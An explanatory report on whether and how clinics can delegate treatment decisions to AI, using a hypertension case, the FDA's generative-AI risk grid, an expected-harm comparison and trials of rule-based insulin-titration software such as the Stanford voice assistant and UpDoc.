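# Delegating treatment decisions to AI: safety and effect on the quality of care

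## What it means for AI to manage treatment

Clinical management means deciding which tests to order, which drug to give and at what dose, whether to refer the patient, and when to follow up. It is distinct from diagnosis, which identifies the disease. Computer programs now do parts of this work with little human involvement in each case. In October 2026, an AI program in Utah began choosing acne medicines and sending the prescriptions to pharmacies without a doctor writing them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Anyone deciding whether to delegate such work to AI needs to know whether it is safe and whether the AI makes better decisions or only faster ones.

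### One diagnosis, three visits

In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse in England measures the blood pressure of a 58-year-old white woman without diabetes at 152/94 (the pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts, over the pressure as it relaxes, in millimetres of mercury). *Hypertension in adults* (2019), from England's guideline body, NICE, allows a clinician to diagnose high blood pressure if the clinic reading is 140/90 or more and the daytime average on a portable monitor is 135/85 or more. Her monitor average is 144/90, so she has high blood pressure. If two doctors applying these criteria disagreed about her diagnosis, one of them would be mistaken.

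At the first visit, her doctor estimates her risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years at 12%. For someone with her blood pressure and risk, NICE asks clinicians to discuss both starting a drug and the patient's preferences, "including no treatment". She could reasonably go home with just advice on salt and exercise, but she opts for a tablet. At her age, that means a calcium-channel blocker, which relaxes the artery walls.

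At the second visit her blood pressure is 148/92, and the target is below 140/90. The doctor first asks whether she has been taking the tablets, and she has. Under NICE guidance, the doctor can then add any one of three drugs: an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (both act on the hormones that narrow blood vessels), or a thiazide-like diuretic, which makes the kidneys shed salt and water. She drives a bus and does not want extra trips to the toilet, so she takes the ACE inhibitor. By the third visit her blood pressure is down to 134/84, but she has a dry cough, a known side effect. The doctor swaps the ACE inhibitor for an ARB.

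In Chicago the same woman might have left the first visit with two drugs in a single pill. This is the preferred starting treatment for anyone at 140/90 or above under the 2025 American guideline, summarised in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*. The two drugs could have come from any of the first-line classes in the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025), with no rule about age. Her 134/84 at the third visit would have met NICE's target but not the American one, which is below 130/80. Neither doctor has done anything wrong. NICE says that its guideline is not mandatory and does not override decisions that suit the individual.

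This is typical of management. Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019), in *Management Reasoning*, point out that a clinician can usually establish at a single point in time whether a diagnosis is correct, without negotiating it with anyone. A management plan has several reasonable versions, depends on what the patient wants and what the local clinic can do, and changes over time. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a randomised trial, gives an example with higher stakes. A hospital patient's scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the upper lung, which has a high chance of being cancer. The right next step might be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, a scheduled biopsy if the health system can be relied on to arrange one, another kind of scan if the patient dreads a biopsy, or repeat imaging if the patient has little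 time left to live.

An AI's treatment plans are therefore harder to grade than its diagnoses, because there is no answer key for them. Some plans are still wrong, however. For our patient, NICE recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, and it tells doctors never to combine the two for high blood pressure. An AI that proposed combining them would be wrong in England, whatever the patient preferred.

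### Fixed rules, language models and mixtures of the two

The word "AI" covers systems that work very differently. A deterministic protocol is a set of fixed rules that always gives the same action for the same inputs. Much of the blood pressure guideline would convert into rules such as "if the patient is 55 or over and has no diabetes, start with a calcium-channel blocker". An engineer can read and test every branch of the program before anyone uses it. Protocols are harder to write where the guideline leaves choices open. For the three drugs at the second visit, a programmer must either pick one for everybody or write a question for the patient to answer. No branch corresponds to NICE's instruction to use clinical judgement for people who are frail or have several diseases.

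A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces answers or plans in words. It can process a sentence like "I'm fine except I cough all night" even if no one anticipated it. It can also give different outputs for the same case, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. In the GPT-4 trial, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024, researchers ran each of the five cases through the model alone five times.

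Some products combine an LLM with a rule-based algorithm. In UpDoc, a diabetes app that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2025, the LLM talks with patients, while a locked deterministic algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan that the patient's own doctor defines, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. The LLM therefore cannot invent a dose. It could still, in principle, give the algorithm a wrong number. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 115 and the system records 150, the algorithm will calculate the dose for 150.

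An AI system can have two parts and still have no fixed rule that decides treatment. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes AMIE, a Google research system in which one agent chats with the patient and another plans the care. Both run on Gemini language models. The planning agent searches a library of 627 guideline documents, reads about six of them in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one. The designers forced its output into a fixed structure, with a citation for each recommendation, but this guarantees only the plan's format, not that its recommendations are right.

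Fixed rules work best in a well-defined scenario, meaning a clinical task with stated eligible patients, known inputs, an accepted protocol, limits on action and a rule for escalation, which is handing a case from the AI to a human clinician. The escalation rule matters as much as the other items. A system that escalates too rarely leaves a sick patient with an AI that can't handle the case, while one that escalates too often sends clinicians so many trivial alerts that it saves them no work.

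### How much of the decision passes to the AI

Delegation comes in degrees, from an AI that only answers questions to one that acts with nobody looking at the individual case:

1. Information. The AI answers questions and the clinician decides. Doctors in the GPT-4 trial used ChatGPT Plus this way, next to Google and ordinary medical reference works.
2. Recommendation. The AI proposes a specific action and a person takes it or leaves it. Welldoc's BlueStar app gives patients insulin dose recommendations of this kind, as The Hospitalist reports.
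3. Action after sign-off. The AI prepares the whole decision, but nothing happens until a clinician approves it. Nolla, the company behind the Utah acne program, works like this for its first 100 patients.
4. Action with review of exceptions or samples. The AI acts, and clinicians look at flagged cases or at a share of the total. After 500 patients, a physician will check at least 10% of Nolla's prescriptions once a month.
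5. Action with no review of single cases. People set the limits in advance and the AI acts inside them. UpDoc comes closest: UpDoc (2026) describes a change of insulin dose within physician-approved limits, a follow-up test and a note in the record, all without an appointment. A clinician can still read the note.

A system is near-autonomous when the AI decides or acts in routine cases and a human sees only exceptions, samples, or a finished plan to sign. The term covers everything from sign-off onwards. It includes sign-off because a doctor who receives a complete plan for a patient they never met is doing something quite different from working out the plan. Asynchronous review means that a clinician checks and authorises the AI's work after its encounter with the patient but before the plan takes effect. Nolla's first 100 prescriptions go through this review. A physician looks at the next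 400 every week, but this is not asynchronous review because the patient may already be using the cream by then.

Reviewing only a sample of treatment decisions has a similar limitation. If physicians review 10% of decisions, up to nine in ten patients receive a treatment that no physician ever checks. The sample may reveal a pattern of errors and so protect later patients, but it does little for the patients whose treatment wasn't reviewed.

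The list does not run strictly from safe to dangerous, because human checkers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A signature on every plan can therefore protect patients less than it seems to. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further in JAMA in August 2026, arguing that once AI alone reliably beats physicians alone at a task, having a physician correct it tends to make results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that argument and the opposing position of the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, which both want AI to support doctors, not replace their judgement. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated exams, and two of the four have a business interest in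 medical AI.

### What "better care" refers to

In 1966, Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied health services, proposed judging the quality of medical care by its structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a clinic has to work with, such as staff, equipment, records and now software. For the woman with high blood pressure, it includes a reliable monitor. Process is what clinicians do, such as asking her about missed tablets before adding a drug. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as whether she has a stroke at 67.

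A process measure records what clinicians did, for example whether the treatment fitted the guideline. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death. Researchers like process measures because results come in within days, whereas outcomes such as strokes take years to appear and have many causes. But a treatment plan can score well on process measures and still be useless. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* describes a patient with badly controlled diabetes for whom all the biomedical evidence supports several insulin injections a day. A prescription for those injections would pass a check against the guideline, even though she lives alone and her arthritis is so severe that she cannot inject.

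A clinic's records of visit length don't show whether AI has improved care. Suppose an AI drafts the plan for our patient's second visit, and the visit takes eight minutes instead of fifteen. If the draft contains the drug the doctor would have chosen anyway, the clinic has saved seven minutes and her care is unchanged. If the AI asked her beforehand about missed tablets and she admitted to skipping half of them, the doctor may have made a better decision by dropping the plan to add a second drug. But if the draft recommended a diuretic and the doctor agreed without finding out that she drives a bus and can't easily stop to use the toilet, she might stop taking it within a week.

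Human doctors can manage treatment badly too. In *Management reasoning scripts*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) studied ten videos of simulated consultations and found several that were quick and confident but served the patient poorly. In one of the least effective, the physician smoothly explained the reasons for treatment, recommended a drug, listed the side effects, arranged the follow-up and ended the visit before the patient had spoken a word.

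The GPT-4 trial found the opposite. Its 92 physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 spent nearly two minutes longer on each case but scored higher on management, 43.0 out of 100 compared with 35.7 for those without. The scores rate the physicians' process on written cases, so they don't show whether patients would have been healthier.

### Safe and better are separate questions

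A system can be safe without improving care. An AI that renewed our patient's tablets exactly as her doctor would have, and called the doctor whenever something looked odd, might never hurt anyone, but her blood pressure would be no lower than if her doctor had renewed them.

The reverse, where average results improve but some patients are harmed, is more worrying because the average hides the harm. Suppose an AI brings 700 of every 1,000 patients to their target where doctors manage 600, but it never asks about dizziness, and five frail patients faint on standing up and break a hip. Something a little like this happened in the GPT-4 trial, which awarded points for good answers without deducting any for bad ones. Scores rose with GPT-4, but the share of answers that graders rated as potentially causing severe harm was about the same, at 7.7% with the model and 7.5% without.

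The imagined hip fractures would be a harm of omission, an injury that occurs because something needed, such as a test, was not done or advised. These harms are easy to overlook because every action in the record can be correct, so a reviewer has to think of what was left out.

Trials often aim to show that a new method is non-inferior to the old one, meaning that it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is a weaker claim than that the new method is better. Suppose 70% of patients reach their blood pressure target under doctors and 69% under an AI, and the researchers set a margin of 5 percentage points. If the statistical uncertainty around that one-point gap runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the trial has shown non-inferiority. If it runs from 7 points worse to 5 points better, the trial has not shown it, even though the observed gap is the same. The choice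 of margin is a significant judgement, because 5 points allows for up to 50 more patients in every thousand whose blood pressure stays too high.

In 2025, Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios, each with three text-chat visits. Specialists who graded the plans found AMIE's management reasoning non-inferior to the doctors'. The patients were actors who could judge the conversations, but the study could not measure whether the plans improved health outcomes such as blood pressure.

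Confidence in a system for real use requires more than one such result. Assurance is the evidence and checks that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so good evidence about an AI managing acne creams does not show that it can safely manage blood pressure tablets. A clinic can gather some of this evidence without risk to patients through shadow testing, in which it runs the AI on live cases and records its outputs but does not use them in care. The clinic can then compare the AI's plan for each patient with the doctor's. Where they differ, someone still has to work out whether the AI made an error or chose another acceptable answer, without knowing how the AI's plan would have turned out, because no patient followed it.

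## Deciding which treatment decisions can be delegated

Clinics delegate treatment one decision at a time. A woman with high blood pressure will need dozens of decisions over the coming years, such as whether to renew her tablets, when to change a dose, and what to do if she faints. An AI might be fit to handle renewals by next month but might never be fit to decide what to do if she faints. The general arguments for and against delegation therefore carry different weight for different decisions.

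### Delay, access and human error

Some harm in long-term treatment comes from failing to change a treatment that isn't working well enough. Suppose our patient's blood pressure is 148/92 in March and her next appointment is in June. For three months she stays on a treatment that her own doctor would call inadequate, and if she misses the June appointment, the wait could stretch to a year. An AI that checked her home readings every week could act within days. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, whose JAMA essay argues for autonomous AI, cite a 2023 randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Medical Economics reports that participants who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those on standard care. But faster adjustment only helps if the changes are right, and a system that can raise a dose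 every few days also has more chances to raise it too far.

Access matters most where there is no doctor. The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes replacing physicians with AI, but one of its sections wrote in a 2026 resolution that AI can help rural primary care physicians provide care similar to that in cities. That claim is about assisting doctors, and a town without a doctor would need AI to do more. The strength of the access argument also depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. If a pharmacist could phone the patient next week, the clinic should compare the AI with the pharmacist, not with three months without care.

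Doctors also make mistakes when they do see the patient. Emanuel and his co-authors say that LLMs already surpass physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. Most of the figures that Medical Economics quotes from their essay concern history-taking and diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 (2025) ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system, also from 2025, was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These results are weak evidence that an AI would choose well between a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor for a bus driver, because a diagnosis can be marked against a known correct answer and a treatment choice like this one often can't.

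An AI doesn't get tired, and one that runs on fixed rules is consistent, but this means it also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI have the same blind spot, which leads each of them to choose the wrong dose for 1% of patients. Over 30 working days, a doctor who makes 20 such decisions a day will give about six patients the wrong dose, while an AI that makes 2,000 a day will give it to about 600. Engineers could correct the AI everywhere in an afternoon, much faster than anyone could retrain a thousand doctors, but only once somebody has noticed the error, which in this example took 30 working days.

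### Whether a doctor's check helps

Emanuel and his co-authors argue against the compromise of having AI propose treatments and a doctor check them. They base their argument on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 in medicine, that compared humans, AI and the two together. Pairing them improved results when humans alone did better than AI alone, but adding a human lowered performance when AI alone did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

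The essay offers two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, in which doctors who rely on AI become less skilled at the task. Researchers have already seen this among endoscopists who work with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

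This is a good argument against assuming that a doctor's signature makes care safer, but a poor one for removing the doctor from any particular decision, because it assumes that AI alone is better at that decision, which has to be shown first. The essay itself cites a few studies since 2024 in which physicians matched or beat AI, for instance at recognising an intermittent irregular heartbeat and in cases with atypical features. The value of a doctor's check also depends on what the doctor knows. A doctor who sees only the AI's summary may well make a good plan worse, but one who remembers relevant facts about the patient, such as a job driving a bus, has something to add.

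### What the visit was for

AMA chief executive John Whyte said in a statement that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs (quoted in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*). Part of this concern is about missing information. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes an AI renewing medication for a patient whose condition has been stable for years. The decision is fairly simple unless the patient's kidney function has recently worsened, someone has added another drug, or the patient has an unexpected symptom. If the change isn't in the record and the AI doesn't ask about it, the AI will renew a drug that may now be dangerous.

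A visit can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. When our patient comes about her tablets, she might mention that she has stopped sleeping, and the nurse might notice that her ankles are swollen. The nurse might also see that a mole on her forearm has changed since the spring, which a renewal protocol has no field to record.

Many doctors already renew long-term prescriptions without seeing the patient, so delegating those renewals to an AI does not take away a visit. Care might even improve if the AI asked every patient about dizziness and new medicines, which a doctor signing forty renewals in a morning may not do. Patients do lose a visit if a clinic uses the AI as a reason to cancel the yearly check-up, but the clinic can delegate the renewals and keep the check-up.

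### Where the professional bodies stand

In 2026, the Texas Medical Association opposed any use of AI as an independent prescriber or as a substitute for a physician in managing care. This went further than the positions of the AMA and the American College of Physicians, which both want AI in a supporting role. The association also asked its delegates to take the matter to the AMA, which then adopted a policy that AI tools for prescribing and care management must work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

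The AMA's other statements from 2026 are harder to reconcile. In June it resolved to study how regulators might oversee and license autonomous clinical AI, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). In October it published a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", and that authority can change as the evidence does. The AMA headlined its article on its November meeting *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

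If an AI's authority should depend on the evidence for it, a good enough trial could justify taking the physician out of some decisions. This conflicts with requiring a physician to lead whatever the evidence, unless "physician-led" can mean that a doctor sets limits in advance and the AI acts within them, as with UpDoc's insulin doses. The AMA has not settled how directly a doctor must be involved in individual decisions.

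The AMA will also press for laws that protect doctors who decline an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws could protect some overrides that leave patients worse off if Emanuel and his co-authors are right about algorithm aversion, but they would encourage doctors to speak up when they disagree with the AI if automation bias is the bigger problem. Both sides have a stake in the question, since two of the essay's authors have business interests in medical AI and the AMA represents the doctors whose work AI would take over.

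### The FDA's risk grid

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. The paper requests comments and is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Its risk grid is still useful to a clinic because it separates two things that people often confuse: how independently an AI function acts, and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output.

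Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis. An AI can give information without directing an action, such as a heart attack risk score. It can give information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care. It can also act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Risk is highest when the AI acts alone and an error would be severe.

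The examples in the table come from the FDA, and their ranking follows Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The third column adds general medical knowledge.

| Function | What the AI does | What a wrong output could do | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises | The rash itches for longer | Low |
| Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Prescribes autonomously | Side effects, or a sore throat that lasts longer | Lower than the stroke order |
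| Adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin | Advises | Blood sugar falls dangerously low | High |
| Whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Advises | A heart attack goes untreated | High |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke (thrombolysis) | Starts the orders autonomously | Bleeding into the brain, or lasting disability from a clot left in place | Higher than the strep prescription |

The insulin example shows why advice can rank high even when the AI takes no action. A patient who reads "take 24 units tonight" and follows it injects the same dose as if the AI controlled the syringe. The only safeguard is that the patient might notice a wrong number, and most patients can't. For this reason, the FDA is considering placing functions that patients use directly higher on the consequences axis. It is considering the same for measurements, because users often can't check them.

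Wording does little to lower the risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A chat that begins with how insulin works may end, ten messages later, with advice on tonight's dose. The FDA would judge the risk by how such conversations realistically go.

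Confirmed strep throat ranks lower than stroke partly because someone has already tested for the infection, so the AI only has to choose the treatment. The ranking still depends on details such as whether the AI asks about allergies before prescribing penicillin, which could kill an allergic patient.

The grid doesn't specify how much evidence each region requires or how the regions correspond to the FDA's existing device classes, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, an approach to risk that considers the probability and severity of harm. On her reading, the grid assumes that a more autonomous AI has less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. Emanuel and his co-authors would dispute this wherever the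 AI is better than its supervisor. The grid also ranks only the danger of using the AI and leaves out what happens to patients who go untreated because the clinic didn't use it.

### A checklist for choosing the decision

A clinic can use the grid to rule out the treatment decisions that are most dangerous to delegate. For each of the others, it needs to look at the particular decision and the setting in which the AI will make it. Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong.

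1. Eligible patients: can the clinic write down who is in and who is out? For blood pressure tablets it might include adults who take one drug and have healthy kidneys, and exclude anyone pregnant, because ACE inhibitors can harm the fetus. Utah's acne program narrows the treatments too. It chooses from a fixed list of creams and other topical products and cannot prescribe tablets.
2. Reliable inputs: where does each fact come from, and how old may it be? A home reading taken with a cuff that is too small looks exactly like a good reading by the time it reaches the AI.
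3. An accepted protocol: do clinicians agree on what to do with those inputs? The open choice among three drugs at our patient's second visit would have to be settled first.
4. Measurable response: will anyone be able to tell whether the treatment worked? Blood pressure shows it within weeks. A blood thinner prescribed to prevent a stroke gives no such signal, and the first sign of failure may be the stroke.
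5. Reversibility: can a clinician undo the action? The cough from an ACE inhibitor goes away after the patient stops the drug, but the damage from a bleed in the brain may be permanent.
6. Time to intervene: how long is it between the error and the injury? An excessive dose of a blood pressure tablet may cause days of dizziness before a fall. Too much insulin can cause harm within hours.
7. A working escalation route: who answers at three on a Sunday morning, and do they have the patient's record and the authority to act? The clinic should find out by sending test cases. It should also count needless referrals, because over-escalation leads to unnecessary care and anxious patients, and in time people stop trusting the alerts.

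Stroke thrombolysis has clear eligibility criteria and an accepted protocol, but it fails on reversibility and leaves almost no time to intervene. Dose changes for our patient do well on all seven if her monitor is reliable and someone answers the phone.

Prescription renewals are more disputed. Mesko considers them a natural first use for patients with stable conditions, while an expert quoted in Medical Economics lists them among the higher-risk uses that need critical testing. Both can be right, since renewals range from moisturiser to lithium, a psychiatric drug whose safe dose is close to its toxic one. The clinic should therefore go through the seven questions for each drug.

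If the answer to one of these questions is "no", the clinic may still be able to delegate the decision in a modified form. If kidney tests in the record are often out of date, the AI can be limited to patients with recent results. If an action is hard to reverse, a doctor can approve it first. The clinic can't fix a missing escalation route this way, because every other safeguard depends on someone taking over when the AI reaches its limits. The AMA's framework and Mesko each add the non-clinical requirement of settling beforehand who is accountable for harm.

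### Comparing expected harm

A decision can pass the checklist and still go better in human hands. To find out, the clinic has to compare the AI with the care that patients would otherwise receive. It should delegate only if:

*AI error rate × severity < human error rate × severity + harm from delayed or absent care*

This example uses invented numbers. A mild side effect that disappears when the patient changes drug counts as 1 harm point, and a death counts as 1,000. An ordinary dosing error causes 5 points of harm on average. Doctors make 40 such errors per 1,000 decisions, which adds up to 200 points. Their patients also wait weeks for appointments, which adds 100 points, for a total of 300. The AI acts without delay but makes 50 errors per 1,000 decisions, for a total of 250 points.

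| Per 1,000 decisions (invented numbers) | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 40 | 50 |
| Harm from those errors, at 5 points each | 200 | 250 |
| Harm from delay | 100 | 0 |
| Total harm | 300 | 250 |

Delegation is better here even though the AI makes more mistakes. The break-even point is 60 errors per 1,000, because 60 errors at 5 points each total 300 points, the same as human care.

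The result depends heavily on the delay. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper suggests comparing a device with a median clinician on the same task. This AI fails by that standard, with 250 points against the clinician's 200, because the comparison leaves out the weeks of waiting. The AI also loses, by 250 to 220, in a clinic that can see patients within days, where delay adds perhaps 20 points. The same system could therefore be worth using in a rural county but not in a city with plenty of doctors. Uncomfortably, the formula makes a less accurate AI acceptable for the people whose care is already worst. A health authority that could send a nurse to the county should compare the AI with the nurse's results.

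Suppose that once in every 10,000 decisions the AI renews an ACE inhibitor for a patient whose kidneys are failing, potassium builds up in her blood, and her heart stops. That is a tenth of a death per 1,000 decisions, or 100 points. The AI's total rises to 350 and delegation becomes the worse option, although the AI's error rate has only risen from 5% to 5.01%. To stay below 300 points, the AI would have to make the fatal error less than once in 20,000 decisions. If the clinic counted a death as 10,000 points instead of 1,000, the limit would be once in 200,000.

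Doctors make fatal errors too, and a fair comparison includes them. If doctors made this particular error once in 20,000 decisions, human care would also lose 350 points and the two would tie. A clinic that counts only the AI's fatal errors will reject systems it ought to use.

Errors this rare are very hard to measure. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a trial with 500 decisions has about a 95% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 20,000, a clinic would need to observe about 60,000 decisions without an error. Few clinics can wait for that, so they would do better to block the errors they can foresee. A fixed rule that stops the AI from renewing an ACE inhibitor without a recent kidney test would prevent many of these deaths. If it prevented more than half of them without sending too many other patients back to the queue, delegation would again be the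 better option.

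## Adjusting insulin doses

The FDA ranks advice on long-acting insulin as high risk in its grid, yet insulin is one of the few treatments that software already adjusts without a clinician approving each change. Much of the reason is how the treatment works.

### Why the dose goes up in steps

Insulin moves sugar from the blood into the body's tissues. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to its own insulin and gradually makes less of it, so many patients eventually inject a long-acting (basal) insulin once a day, which works overnight and between meals. Clinicians can't calculate the right dose in advance, since two people of the same weight might need 20 units and 60 units. They start with a low dose and raise it in steps until blood sugar reaches the target, a process called titration.

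The usual guide is fasting glucose, which the patient measures before breakfast. After about eight hours without food, the reading mostly reflects whether the basal insulin was enough. It can miss a peak after lunch, or a dip at 3 a.m. that has corrected itself by 7 a.m.

A new dose of long-acting insulin takes about three days to reach its full effect. A patient on 20 units who added 4 units every night would be injecting 32 units by the third night, before the first increase had reached its full effect.

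The danger of low blood sugar also limits how fast a dose can be raised. Below about 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) people may shake, sweat and become confused, and a severe low can cause a seizure, a coma or death. Moderately high blood sugar takes years to damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Protocols raise the dose slowly and cut it quickly because another week at 180 mg/dL does a patient very little harm, while an hour at 35 mg/dL could be fatal.

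### Two weeks on a sample protocol

Consider an invented patient, a 61-year-old warehouse worker with type 2 diabetes who injects 20 units at bedtime. His doctor sets a fasting target of 80 to 130 mg/dL and a maximum dose of 40 units, and chooses this protocol (also invented):

- Every three days, average the last three morning readings. Above 180, add 4 units. From 131 to 180, add 2 units. At 130 or below, leave the dose alone.
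- After any single reading below 70, cut the dose by 4 units that evening and allow no increase for seven days.
- After a second low in those seven days, or any reading below 54, stop and call the clinic.

| Days | Morning readings (mg/dL) | Average | What the protocol does | Bedtime dose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 196, 204, 188 | 196 | Adds 4 units | 24 |
| 4–6 | 182, 170, 164 | 172 | Adds 2 units | 26 |
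| 7–9 | 158, 149, 143 | 150 | Adds 2 units | 28 |
| 10 | 138 | – | Waits | 28 |
| 11 | 66 | – | Cuts 4 units, blocks increases for a week | 24 |
| 12–14 | 128, 135, 139 | 134 | Blocks the 2 units now due | 24 |

On the evening of day 10 he worked late and skipped dinner, which is probably why he woke with a blood glucose of 66 mg/dL. A doctor who knew this might have left him on 28 units and told him to eat. The protocol cuts the dose whatever the reason for the low, and three days later it rules out an increase that his average would otherwise have justified. He may reach his target a week later than necessary, but that short delay is worth accepting because the same rule protects patients whose lows have no such harmless cause.

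The low reading needs its own rule because an average can hide it. The readings for days 10 to 12 average 111, which is well within the target.

The protocol changed the patient's insulin dose four times in two weeks. His doctor used judgement to choose the protocol's rules at the start. If a doctor had adjusted the dose only at appointments, he would probably still be on 20 units.

### A trial with a smart speaker

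*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a system of this kind at four Stanford primary care clinics. Patients on insulin typically get a dose change only at visits three to six months apart, and the system was meant to allow changes between visits. The study screened 330 people and enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes, 16 in each of two groups.

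In the first group, each patient's clinician used a web portal to choose a protocol that set a starting dose, a target range and rules for changing the dose. The patient then spent about two minutes a day telling an Amazon smart speaker their fasting glucose and recent insulin use, and the program replied with the dose to take. In the second group, clinicians adjusted insulin as usual, and the patients' speakers only reminded them to fill in an online log.

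| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose goal | 13 of 16 (81%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Mean change in fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Insulin taken as instructed, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Mean number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Mean number of diabetes visits | 1.3 | 1.3 |
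| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

The median for usual care is "more than 56 days" because the trial ended on day 56, when fewer than half of that group had reached the right dose. The program responded to all 11 episodes of low blood sugar in the voice group by reducing the dose, without a clinician stepping in. Patients' distress about their diabetes fell slightly in the voice group and rose slightly in the usual-care group.

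The number of dose changes probably explains most of the difference. Sharif Vakili, who helped run the trial and is now chief executive of UpDoc, argued in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that if patients get five times as much care, they will do better, and "it's not particularly mysterious". The trial gives no reason to think the program picked a better dose on any given day than a doctor would have. It applied a doctor-approved rule about seven times, while usual care changed the dose fewer than two times. Quicker decisions improved care here because the patients' main problem was spending months on too little insulin. A nurse phoning every few days might have done just as well, but the trial didn't test that.

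Nayak and colleagues note that blood sugar got worse under usual care, which may exaggerate the software's benefit. They also couldn't tell whether a blank log entry meant that the patient had skipped the insulin or just hadn't recorded it, so the adherence figures are weak evidence. The software's developers also ran the trial. No severe lows occurred among 16 people in eight weeks, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as one patient in six.

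### Evidence about rules and evidence about language models

Emanuel and his co-authors cite this trial in their case for autonomous AI, but the system contained no LLM. The team built it on Amazon's Alexa and finished it in February 2021. Nayak and colleagues describe it as "rules based and deterministic", and write that they did not design the technology to let the AI decide the dose. The AI handled the conversation.

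The trial therefore supports the idea that adjusting doses every few days by a fixed protocol works better than adjusting them at occasional appointments. A larger trial of another rule-based program, d-Nav, also supports this idea. Bergenstal and colleagues reported the results for 181 people with type 2 diabetes in The Lancet in 2019. Average blood sugar over the previous few months (HbA1c) fell by 1.0 percentage point with d-Nav and professional support, and by 0.3 with professional support alone.

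Patients in the Stanford trial logged data on 50 of the 56 days on average, which also suggests that patients will tolerate a daily conversation with a machine, at least for eight weeks. That is encouraging for a product built on an LLM, which should be easier to talk to than Alexa was in 2021. But an LLM could also fail in new ways, such as recording "one-thirty-something, I think" as 130 or telling a worried patient that feeling shaky is normal. The trial provides no evidence on how often a modern model would make either mistake.

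### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

UpDoc grew out of the Stanford work, although Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the trial used an earlier research system. The public record of UpDoc's clearance (K253281) consists mainly of the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* and the company's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. Together, the two documents describe a division of labour close to the one in the sample protocol.

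The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the rules for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if blood sugar is too high or too low. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and whether they took their insulin. They can enter this in the app by typing, voice or chat, and a glucose meter or continuous sensor can send readings directly.

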